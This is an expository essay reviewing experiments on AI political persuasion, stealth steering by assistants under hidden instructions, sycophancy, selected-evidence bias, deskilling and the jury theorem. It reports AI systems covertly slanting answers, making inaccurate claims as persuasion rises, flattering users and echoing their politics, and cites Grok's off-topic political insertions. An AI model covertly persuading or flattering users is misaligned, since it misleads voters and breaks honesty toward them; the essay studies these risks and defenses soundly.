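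The argument depends on people becoming attached to AI systems and, once attached, absorbing political views from them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the first part in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity, and had 2,028 UK adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They also raised reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, by 2.7 points. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions, and the typical model released in 2025 already leaned somewhat in that direction.

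However, people tired of the warm versions. Participants initially rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but within the month the gap fell to 4 points. Participants also felt less understood over time. Those who discussed UK policy scored 8.6 points lower on reliance on the AI than those who discussed personal matters, so political conversation may be a poor way to build the bond that the argument requires. Kirk and colleagues studied wellbeing, not persuasion, so the second part of the argument remains open.

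One-way messages can also change political attitudes. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, in which reading AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor using a conversation instead was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Larger experiments have since shown an advantage for conversation, but those conversations were between strangers and lasted only a few minutes.

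### What a few minutes of argument can do

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They assigned 76,977 UK adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

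The average persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. Combining the most effective model, training and instructions would have moved them by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the accepted manuscript of the *Levers* study, reading a 200-word message from an AI model moved people by 6 to 7 points, and a conversation added roughly 3 more.

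A short written message moved people 6 points in a paid survey, while political advertising moves actual votes by less than one point. The messages and outcomes differ, so these figures can't be used to convert survey effects into votes. But they suggest that much of a survey effect can disappear when people aren't paid for their attention, which is a reason for caution about all the other numbers.

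In the *Levers* experiments, giving the model information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than half a point on average, although many people had expected personal data to be the source of AI's persuasive power. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to the participant's moral values, a favourite technique among political psychologists, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

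Claims became less accurate as persuasion improved. About 81% of claims were accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was instructed to use information and 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since instructing a model to invent evidence increased its false claims without making it more convincing. Accuracy more likely fell because a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones. This again blurs the boundaries, because a conversation full of checkable claims looks like an attempt to inform, and few people will check 25 claims in nine minutes.

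A persuader doesn't need a leading company's best model. Researchers paired a small open model with a second model trained to predict which of a dozen possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and always sent that reply. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model of the time. Anyone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, although they would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

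Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues, summarised by Vargiu and Nai, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of this persisted a month later. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. They also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, where voters had no party label to guide them. Measure B would probably resemble the Massachusetts measure. Across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning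 candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, although all were instructed to stay factual. Nature Asia pointed out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. A debater typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received coaching. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much material it can supply on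 demand, and much less from insight into the person it is talking to.

A changed opinion doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and packing the conversation with information produced the fewest. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A campaign using a chatbot might therefore gain more by prompting its sympathisers to act than by converting its opponents.

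The same abilities can correct false beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a unit for comparing studies that equals the typical spread of participants' answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives this figure and reports the most realistic test so far of AI persuasion outside a survey.

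### Eight weeks of stealth arguments

In survey experiments, researchers arrange the persuasive conversation, so the results don't show how often one would occur if people used an assistant for their own purposes. To find out, Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search, voice and file upload, much like a commercial chatbot, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The assistant ran on two commercially available models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and participants could bring over their preferences from the AI they already used.

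For the first four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, which gave them time to get used to the assistant. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. Another 1,422 got an assistant with a hidden instruction about universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

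Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to argue against whatever the participant already thought about UBI. It was to bring up UBI only if the conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation, and then to add just one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI to give persuasion a good chance of working. Most Americans have no firm view of it, it doesn't divide neatly by party, and it fits into conversations about money and work. AI developers also have an interest in UBI as a response to unemployment caused by AI, so a company might conceivably want to promote it.

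After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 standard deviations, or about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, towards the side the assistant argued for. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, so the effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The single overt conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on the same scale.

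This is partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned UBI to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, that share had risen to 60%, but UBI still appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who never heard it, the effect on those who did is

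0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. More exposure didn't help either. The researchers replayed participants' earlier conversations to predict who would offer the most openings. The third of the group with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

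The arguments were probably too brief to change views much, and their effect may also have faded. Sentences that named UBI totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations offered an opening to bring up UBI within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the past week. People's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the difference could have another cause. But fading would fit the weekly surveys, which showed no sign of the effect building up over time.

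The experiment is also a small test of whether trust makes people easier to persuade. The views of participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others. This difference is consistent with the argument about companions, but it could easily be due to chance, and using a general-purpose assistant for four weeks is very different from having a friendship.

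Several of the experiment's limits suggest that ordinary use would persuade people even less. Voters hold firmer views on most issues than on UBI, participants were paid to keep talking, and the platform nudged them towards economics. Other limits suggest that the effect could be larger outside the experiment. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, but a company could also train the model to persuade, as in the *Levers* experiments, or have it favour slanted sources in its searches. Participants knew the study might expose them to persuasive material, which may have made them wary. They were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters overall. Because the first result was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how long even the overt effect lasted.

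An agent might avoid some of the obstacles this assistant faced. The assistant mostly had to wait for users to raise a suitable subject, and exposure rose once the platform started suggesting subjects. An agent that prepares a morning briefing or follows city hall for a user chooses subjects as part of its job, so it wouldn't lack openings. But the results for people with many openings suggest that frequent brief mentions still wouldn't change users' views much. To have more effect, the agent would have to argue at greater length, which users would be more likely to notice.

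### The voter who asks for advice

A side experiment on the same platform comes closer to the situation of someone who raises the subject themselves by asking an assistant about their ballot. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned the 4,423 people then enrolled to one of two assistants and paid them to discuss social media with it. One assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other gave a balanced account. The slanted assistant moved views by 0.168 standard deviations relative to the balanced one.

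| Condition | How the topic came up | What the assistant did | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth, on UBI | The assistant waited for an opening | Added a sentence or two | 0.034 |
| Slanted assistant, on social media | Researchers asked users to discuss it | Presented the benefits and played down the harms | 0.168 |
| Overt, on UBI | Researchers arranged the conversation | Argued against the user's view throughout | 0.36 |

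A voter who asks what Measure B would do is most like the person in the middle row, who wants to discuss the subject, expects a fair account, and doesn't know about any instruction given to the assistant. The slant also worked partly through information mediation, since the assistant was instructed to word its web searches to turn up evidence of benefits and to feature the sources that supported them. Among the five survey questions, one of the largest shifts was in participants' beliefs about whether scientists agree that social media is harmful, which is the kind of question people ask an assistant.

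The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had not preregistered this experiment's analysis, as they had for the main one, and attitudes to social media may be easier to shift than attitudes to a tax. Partisans choosing between well-known candidates would probably shift less. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had practically disappeared by the final survey, about nine weeks after the slanted instruction ended. But this fading offers little protection for a ballot question, because many people look for advice in the last few days before they vote.

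It is easy to misjudge what such effects would mean for an election. Velez and colleagues treated one of their survey questions, on a UBI of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Stealth persuasion moved support by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. Suppose that half the electorate uses an assistant that quietly favours Measure B, and that support among those users rises by that one point:

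change in the result = share of voters using the assistant × change among them = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points.

If the measure was heading for defeat with 49.8% of the vote, it would now pass with 50.3%. The gap between yes and no would change by a full percentage point, because the votes gained by the yes side come from the no side.

But the confidence interval for that one point runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Halving it puts the change in the result between −0.8 and about 1.9 points, so the data are compatible with no effect or a slight backfire. The calculation may also overstate the effect. In the experiment, the assistant always argued against the participant's existing view. A provider that wanted Measure B to pass would have few votes to gain among users who already supported it. If those supporters made up half of all users, the change in the result would be closer to a quarter of a point.

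A small group of voters who ask for advice could matter more than a large group who hear an occasional remark. In mid-October, 8% of US adults were getting election information from chatbots, according to the Pew survey described earlier. If all of them used assistants slanted the same way, and each conversation had the same 21-point effect as the overt one about UBI, the result would move by about 1.7 points (0.08 × 21). This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because these people use competing products, many have already made up their minds, and few would tolerate such open advocacy when they had asked for information.

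Velez and colleagues stress that political conversations are rare. They cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. On their own platform, the midterms came up in 0.74% of conversations. But a small share of conversations can involve a larger share of people. That 0.74% came to 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants, or nearly one for every two people, over eight weeks in which they were paid to talk. Some participants must have had several of these conversations, and many had none. Still, a voter who mostly talks to an AI about other things needs only one conversation to get advice on a ballot measure.

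### Steering that people notice, and steering they might not

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. Velez and colleagues recount that the users' questions ranged from baseball to sinus treatments. The episode showed how a change inside one company could put the same political claim in front of a great many people at once. It was also easy to spot, because the claim had nothing to do with what users had asked.

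In the UBI experiment, people in the stealth group were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the restrained assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.12). They were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the experiment and trusted it no less. A company that argued harder or more often would presumably lose more goodwill, and the researchers see this commercial cost as a limit on covert persuasion. It may restrain a company that depends on subscriptions more than an owner who cares about a particular vote and can afford to lose customers.

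Both cases involved an assistant bringing up something its user hadn't asked about. A slanted answer to a direct question is less conspicuous. Someone who asks about Measure B expects to read about it, and could easily miss the absence of a paragraph on costs. Outsiders can still catch this kind of slant by asking an assistant the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes, as Velez and colleagues recommend. Such audits would work best against a provider that slants everyone's answers alike. They would be less effective against one that slants answers according to what it remembers about each user, since an auditor's test account has no such history. The public record is also skewed towards failed attempts, because successful covert steering would leave no episode to report.

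Warnings give users some protection. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short notice before talking to a model instructed to change their minds. The notice explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 on housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 on fifteen political questions.

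The notice cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. Telling participants which side the model would argue made no detectable difference beyond the general notice. Their overall trust in AI didn't fall significantly. The second experiment was imprecise, and the general notice's effect there narrowly missed statistical significance, but together the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that a notice of a few sentences can reduce how much a model changes people's views.

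These results are relevant to an assistant that argues honestly under a hidden instruction. If reminding people that a model may have an agenda halves its effect, then much of that effect depended on people not thinking about agendas. The other half remained even among participants who knew which side the model would take. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and they still shifted their views. The arguments themselves therefore account for some of the persuasion, whether or not their facts are right.

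Halving persuasion doesn't necessarily improve judgment, however, because participants may have given every argument less weight rather than become better at recognising one-sided ones. If so, a warning would also weaken an AI system that was talking someone out of a conspiracy theory, a possibility that Orchinik and Rand leave for future research. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT explain economists' consensus to people who held a misconception about the economy. It was less persuasive when participants perceived it as politically biased. A politician could therefore make an accurate chatbot less persuasive to voters by calling it partisan, without rebutting anything it wrote.

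Nobody has yet tested whether a warning works against stealth persuasion. Orchinik and Rand's participants read a warning immediately before a conversation about politics, when it was easy to apply. A user who saw the same warning when signing up for an assistant would have to remember it months later, while asking about their household budget. The provider also controls whether users see the warning, and a provider that was steering its users would have little reason to show it.

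## Agents that agree with their users and think in their place

An agent can weaken its users' judgment even without hidden instructions, by telling them what they already believe or by doing the reasoning they would otherwise have done themselves, and users tend to like both.

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Users are often right, and a chatbot that agrees with a correct claim, such as that Measure B would raise the sales tax, is not being sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, which is endorsing a claim, or failing to challenge it, when the context calls for correction. Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter, told NPR that ChatGPT was "just kind of a people pleaser", but used it for his ballot anyway.

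### Why training and memory favour agreement

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare two answers to the same question, then making the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they preferred. If people like hearing that they are right, as they seem to, the model learns to agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A single conversation with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it, yet they trusted and preferred such models.

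Still, approval may explain less than this suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human preferences. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 9 to 11 percentage points in two collections but only 1.5 points in the third. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. In the worst case, the gap reached 23 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships on Chatbot Arena, a site where members of the public vote on competing answers.

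Sycophancy can also arise when developers have an AI model grade the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules that emphasised such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% under rules that suppressed them. The researchers had picked the values most likely to cause trouble. When they chose values at random, the rate rose for some and fell for others.

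Memory has a larger effect. When the same team put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. These users were synthetic, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found something similar with 38 US students who had used a chatbot for two weeks. They asked five models for advice about conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised the share of answers that did not fault that person by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

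Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model could infer them, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Two weeks of mostly homework and household questions often revealed little about those views. An agent that reads its user's email and calendar would have much more evidence of them.

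### Evidence chosen because it agrees

Suppose a user is 60% sure that Measure B would shorten bus journeys. An agent that knows this sends three supporting items: a news story, a consultant's estimate and an example from another city. The user treats each as twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. A probability of 60% is the same as odds of 1.5 to 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 2 for each item:

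1.5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 12

Odds of 12 to 1 are a probability of about 92%. The user would be right to be that sure if the agent had picked the items without regard to the user's opinion, but it looked for items that agreed with it. If the agent could have found three such items whether or not the claim was true, finding them is not evidence either way, and the user should still be 60% sure.

All three items may be accurate, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. Meanwhile, a neighbour who is 60% sure that the claim is false gets three items supporting that view and ends up 92% sure. The two people's estimates began 20 points apart and are now about 85 points apart. The example assumes that supporting material is easy to find for either side. If it were scarce for false claims, finding three items would be evidence that the claim is true, but most political questions have plenty of material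 on both sides.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) proves a more general version. If a chatbot draws its examples from the user's current hypothesis, a population of perfectly rational users gets no closer to the truth on average, while each individual grows more confident. This happens even if the users have no bias of their own, as long as they assume that the examples are a fair sample.

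They then used an old psychology puzzle to test this on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was "three even numbers". People tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them further examples. With the default chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the examples were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points. The default chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm whatever the participant guessed.

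However, every group used a chatbot, and people working alone also tend to test examples that fit their guess. The chatbot may therefore mainly have failed to correct this habit rather than created it. The puzzle is also very different from politics, where people start with stronger views. Batista told NPR that a voter who researches a ballot this way might "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". That is a reasonable worry, but the puzzle could not establish it.

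### Does agreement make people more extreme?

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that directly tested political views, with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to validate one group's views on gun control and to challenge another's. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without any such instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

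*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.0 points, while the challenging one reduced extremity by 2.3 points. The uninstructed chatbot had no significant effect on extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction. These experiments therefore show that a very agreeable chatbot can make people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbots do so.

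The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots that supplied one-sided supporting facts left people more extreme than chatbots that supplied opposing facts. When the chatbots gave no facts, it made no difference to extremity whether they validated people or disagreed with them, although people enjoyed validation more. This fits the selected-evidence account well. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, which supports the argument's third premise, that citizens can't readily notice the fault.

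A system that follows its user's politics could also cut that user off from opposing views. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play five political characters, from far left to far right, in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. In the main results, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different characters. Grok suggested conservative authors to the far-right character more than 90% of the time and to the far-left one less than 4% of the time. The characters had instructions to win the chatbot over, so they were pushier than most users. But in 7,674 real conversations, older versions of ChatGPT also tended to pick up their users' partisan vocabulary, such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker".

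Marchal and colleagues say a person is in an *epistemic silo* when their agent never shows them an unfamiliar viewpoint. They think an agent might cause this simply by being efficient, because it goes straight to an answer and skips the searching in which people come across things by chance.

The main evidence against all this comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest, how much to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers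 more accurate, by 0.12, on tasks that had a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82% expected people to move apart.

This probably happened because a slanted adviser still passes on useful information. More than a third of the considerations this chatbot raised went against the user's leaning, whereas the agent in the Bayesian example sent none that did. Users who expect some flattery can also discount it. Making the chatbot much more sycophantic weakened the convergence but didn't reverse it. The result makes it hard to argue that agreeable chatbots always drive their users apart, although few of the 30 tasks touched on party loyalty, and political attitudes could change differently.

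### When the agreement comes from an opponent

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, June 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant picked an issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and the experiment separately varied whether it agreed with them. People expect their own side to agree and the other side to disagree, so half the conversations went against expectations.

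The researchers compared all other participants with those who heard agreement from their own party. The main outcome was how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Chatbot's party and position | Change in the warmth gap | Change in the perceived policy gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 |

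A disagreeing opponent also narrowed the warmth gap by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Unexpected conversations did better than expected ones by 2.7 points in a direct comparison, which the researchers had not preregistered. A month later, nearly all the differences had gone.

Agreement from an opponent reduced hostility, so agreement isn't always divisive. Its effect depends partly on what the user learns from it about other people. An ordinary assistant that agrees with a Republican gives that person no reason to think better of Democrats. In the experiment, agreement and disagreement also made no measurable difference to how extreme people's positions were, which fits poorly with the findings of Rathje and colleagues. One possible reason is that participants rated their support for a summary of their own words,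 so many may have started near the top of the scale.

Not everyone would welcome both effects in the table. The disagreeing member of a participant's own party mainly made people cooler towards their own side, which reduces polarisation without increasing goodwill towards opponents.

### Reasoning that people stop practising

*Cognitive deskilling* is the loss of a mental skill through lack of practice. Marchal and colleagues think agents could make it worse than chatbots do. Someone who asks a chatbot about Measure B has at least noticed that the measure matters. An agent told to look after its user's interests at city hall identifies such measures itself, and the user may lose the curiosity that leads people to find gaps in their own knowledge.

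Most of the evidence so far is about people making less effort or giving weaker answers on one occasion when they use AI, which doesn't show that anybody has lost an ability. Two studies that Marchal and colleagues cite are typical. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025 and found that those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Stadler and colleagues had students research a scientific question in 2024. Those who used ChatGPT found the task easier than those who used a search engine, but justified their conclusions less well.

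To show that using AI erodes a skill, researchers have to test people without the tool. Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4. The students did 48% better in practice than classmates without it, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the lower exam scores. Even this result is closer to students failing to learn a skill than to losing one they already had.

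Political judgment differs from mathematics in ways that could make the danger smaller or larger. It could be smaller because many voters would never have read the county's fiscal analysis, so an agent often replaces little reasoning, whereas students would otherwise have done the exercises themselves. Adults can also keep practising political judgment by arguing with family and colleagues. It could be larger because voters have no equivalent of the exam that shows students they have stopped learning. Even after Measure B passes, voters can't see what would have happened without it. Part of the skill is also deciding what one cares about, which has no correct answer to check against. An experiment on political deskilling would have to follow people for months, remove the agent and then measure whether they could still tell a good argument from a bad one on an unfamiliar issue.

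### Newspapers, unions, friends and agents

Suppose three voters know little about Measure B. One follows the local newspaper's editorial, another follows the bus drivers' union, and the third asks a friend who used to plan bus routes. None of them has reasoned the question through, but few people would call them irresponsible. It isn't obvious why a fourth voter, who asks an agent, should be judged differently.

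The union and the newspaper give their advice in public, where others can challenge it, and everyone knows what the union wants. The friend is the hardest to distinguish from an agent, because her advice is also private and personal, and friends flatter people too. If deferring to her is reasonable, privacy and personal tailoring alone don't make deference to an agent unreasonable.

A better test is whether the advice would change if the voter leaned the other way. The friend formed her view of the measure before anyone asked, and a good friend would tell a supporter and an opponent much the same thing. If an agent's summary shifts with its user's politics, its agreement is no better as evidence than the three items in the Bayesian example. If the summary stays the same, the agent deserves deference in proportion to its accuracy, which might mean more deference than the friend deserves.

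Users can check whether an agent is just agreeing with them by turning off its memory, starting a new conversation and asking the same question as though they held the opposite view. If the conclusion flips, the agent was repeating their own view back to them the first time. The check can't expose a slant that the provider applies to everybody. Most people won't bother with it, but a journalist could run it for them.

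Marchal and colleagues set a higher standard for warranted trust, which requires agents to show competence in the relevant field, be honest about what they don't know, and lay out their reasoning so that others can refute it, including when the conclusion would no longer hold. Current models fall short on the reasoning, because a model's explanation can be a plausible story about an answer it reached another way. People rationalise too, but the voter has probably seen how the friend's earlier advice turned out.

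It also matters which questions a voter delegates. Any competent source can supply the cost of Measure B, but whether better buses are worth another half cent of sales tax depends on the voter's own priorities, which an agent has to guess. Voters keep their epistemic agency while deferring to an agent if they chose it for a reason and would stop using it if that reason no longer held. They give up more if they gradually came to accept its answers without deciding to, even if the answers are the same.

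### Agents that improve reasoning

Some researchers who worry about deskilling also expect agents to help people think. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent could flag fallacies in a politician's speech, argue against a group that has agreed too quickly, or act as an "attention guardian" that filters out clickbait so people have more time for what matters. An agent could also help a layperson question an expert by explaining jargon and checking the advice for conflicts of interest.

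Raising counterarguments has the most evidence behind it, though all of it comes from studies of chatbots. In the trials described earlier, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Chatbots that Rathje and colleagues built to challenge users made people less extreme and less certain. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people wrote more responsive and better-developed replies to a chatbot from the other party.

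But an agent that always argues against its user can make them less certain without necessarily making them more accurate, because it too chooses evidence based on the user's opinion. Three opposing items would take the user who was 60% sure of shorter bus journeys down to 16%, which is no more justified than the rise to 92%. In the number puzzle, 14% of people found the rule when the examples were picked to contradict their guesses, about half the share who found it with random examples. The best aid is probably an agent that gathers evidence as if it didn't know what its user thinks, but this is hard to combine with a long memory.

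The case for having agents flag manipulation and manage attention still rests mostly on argument. The written warning that Orchinik and Rand tested halved persuasion, but a useful flag would also have to help people reject bad arguments while still accepting good ones. An attention guardian has a similar problem, because a filter that removes clickbait can also remove a story that its user would find distressing or dull but needs to know about.

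People may not choose agents that challenge them. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues preferred sycophantic chatbots to challenging ones, and those in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were least satisfied when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them. But there seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with 102 other models, they found no trend towards more sycophancy. Providers therefore have little commercial reason to make their assistants either more flattering or more willing to argue.

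## When many citizens rely on the same few models

An agent that misleads or flatters a voter affects one vote. Across thousands of voters, unrelated mistakes mostly cancel out. The fourth premise is that mistakes made through agents add up instead, because many people use the same few models, which tend to err in the same direction. A theorem about voting shows how much this could matter.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

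In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out his theorem in modern form, for a choice between two options, one of which is right. The theorem assumes *competence*, which means that every voter has the same chance of being right, above 50%. It also assumes *independence*, which means that knowing whether one voter is right doesn't help predict whether another is. If both hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

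Suppose 101 voters each have a 60% chance of being right about whether Measure B would shorten bus journeys. On average, 60.6 of them will be right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 voters. A correct majority needs 51, which is about two standard deviations below the average, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose all 101 ask the same agent, which is right 90% of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each voter is better informed than before, but because they all vote the same way, the majority is right only 90% of the time.

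It doesn't take all 101 to cause this. Suppose 30 voters follow the agent and the other 71 decide for themselves. When the agent is right, only 21 of the 71 need to be right as well, which is practically certain. When it is wrong, 51 of the 71 need to be right. On average only 42.6 are, and they reach 51 less than 3% of the time. The majority's chance of being right is therefore

0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.90.

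| Voters who follow the agent, out of 101 | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 101 | 90% |

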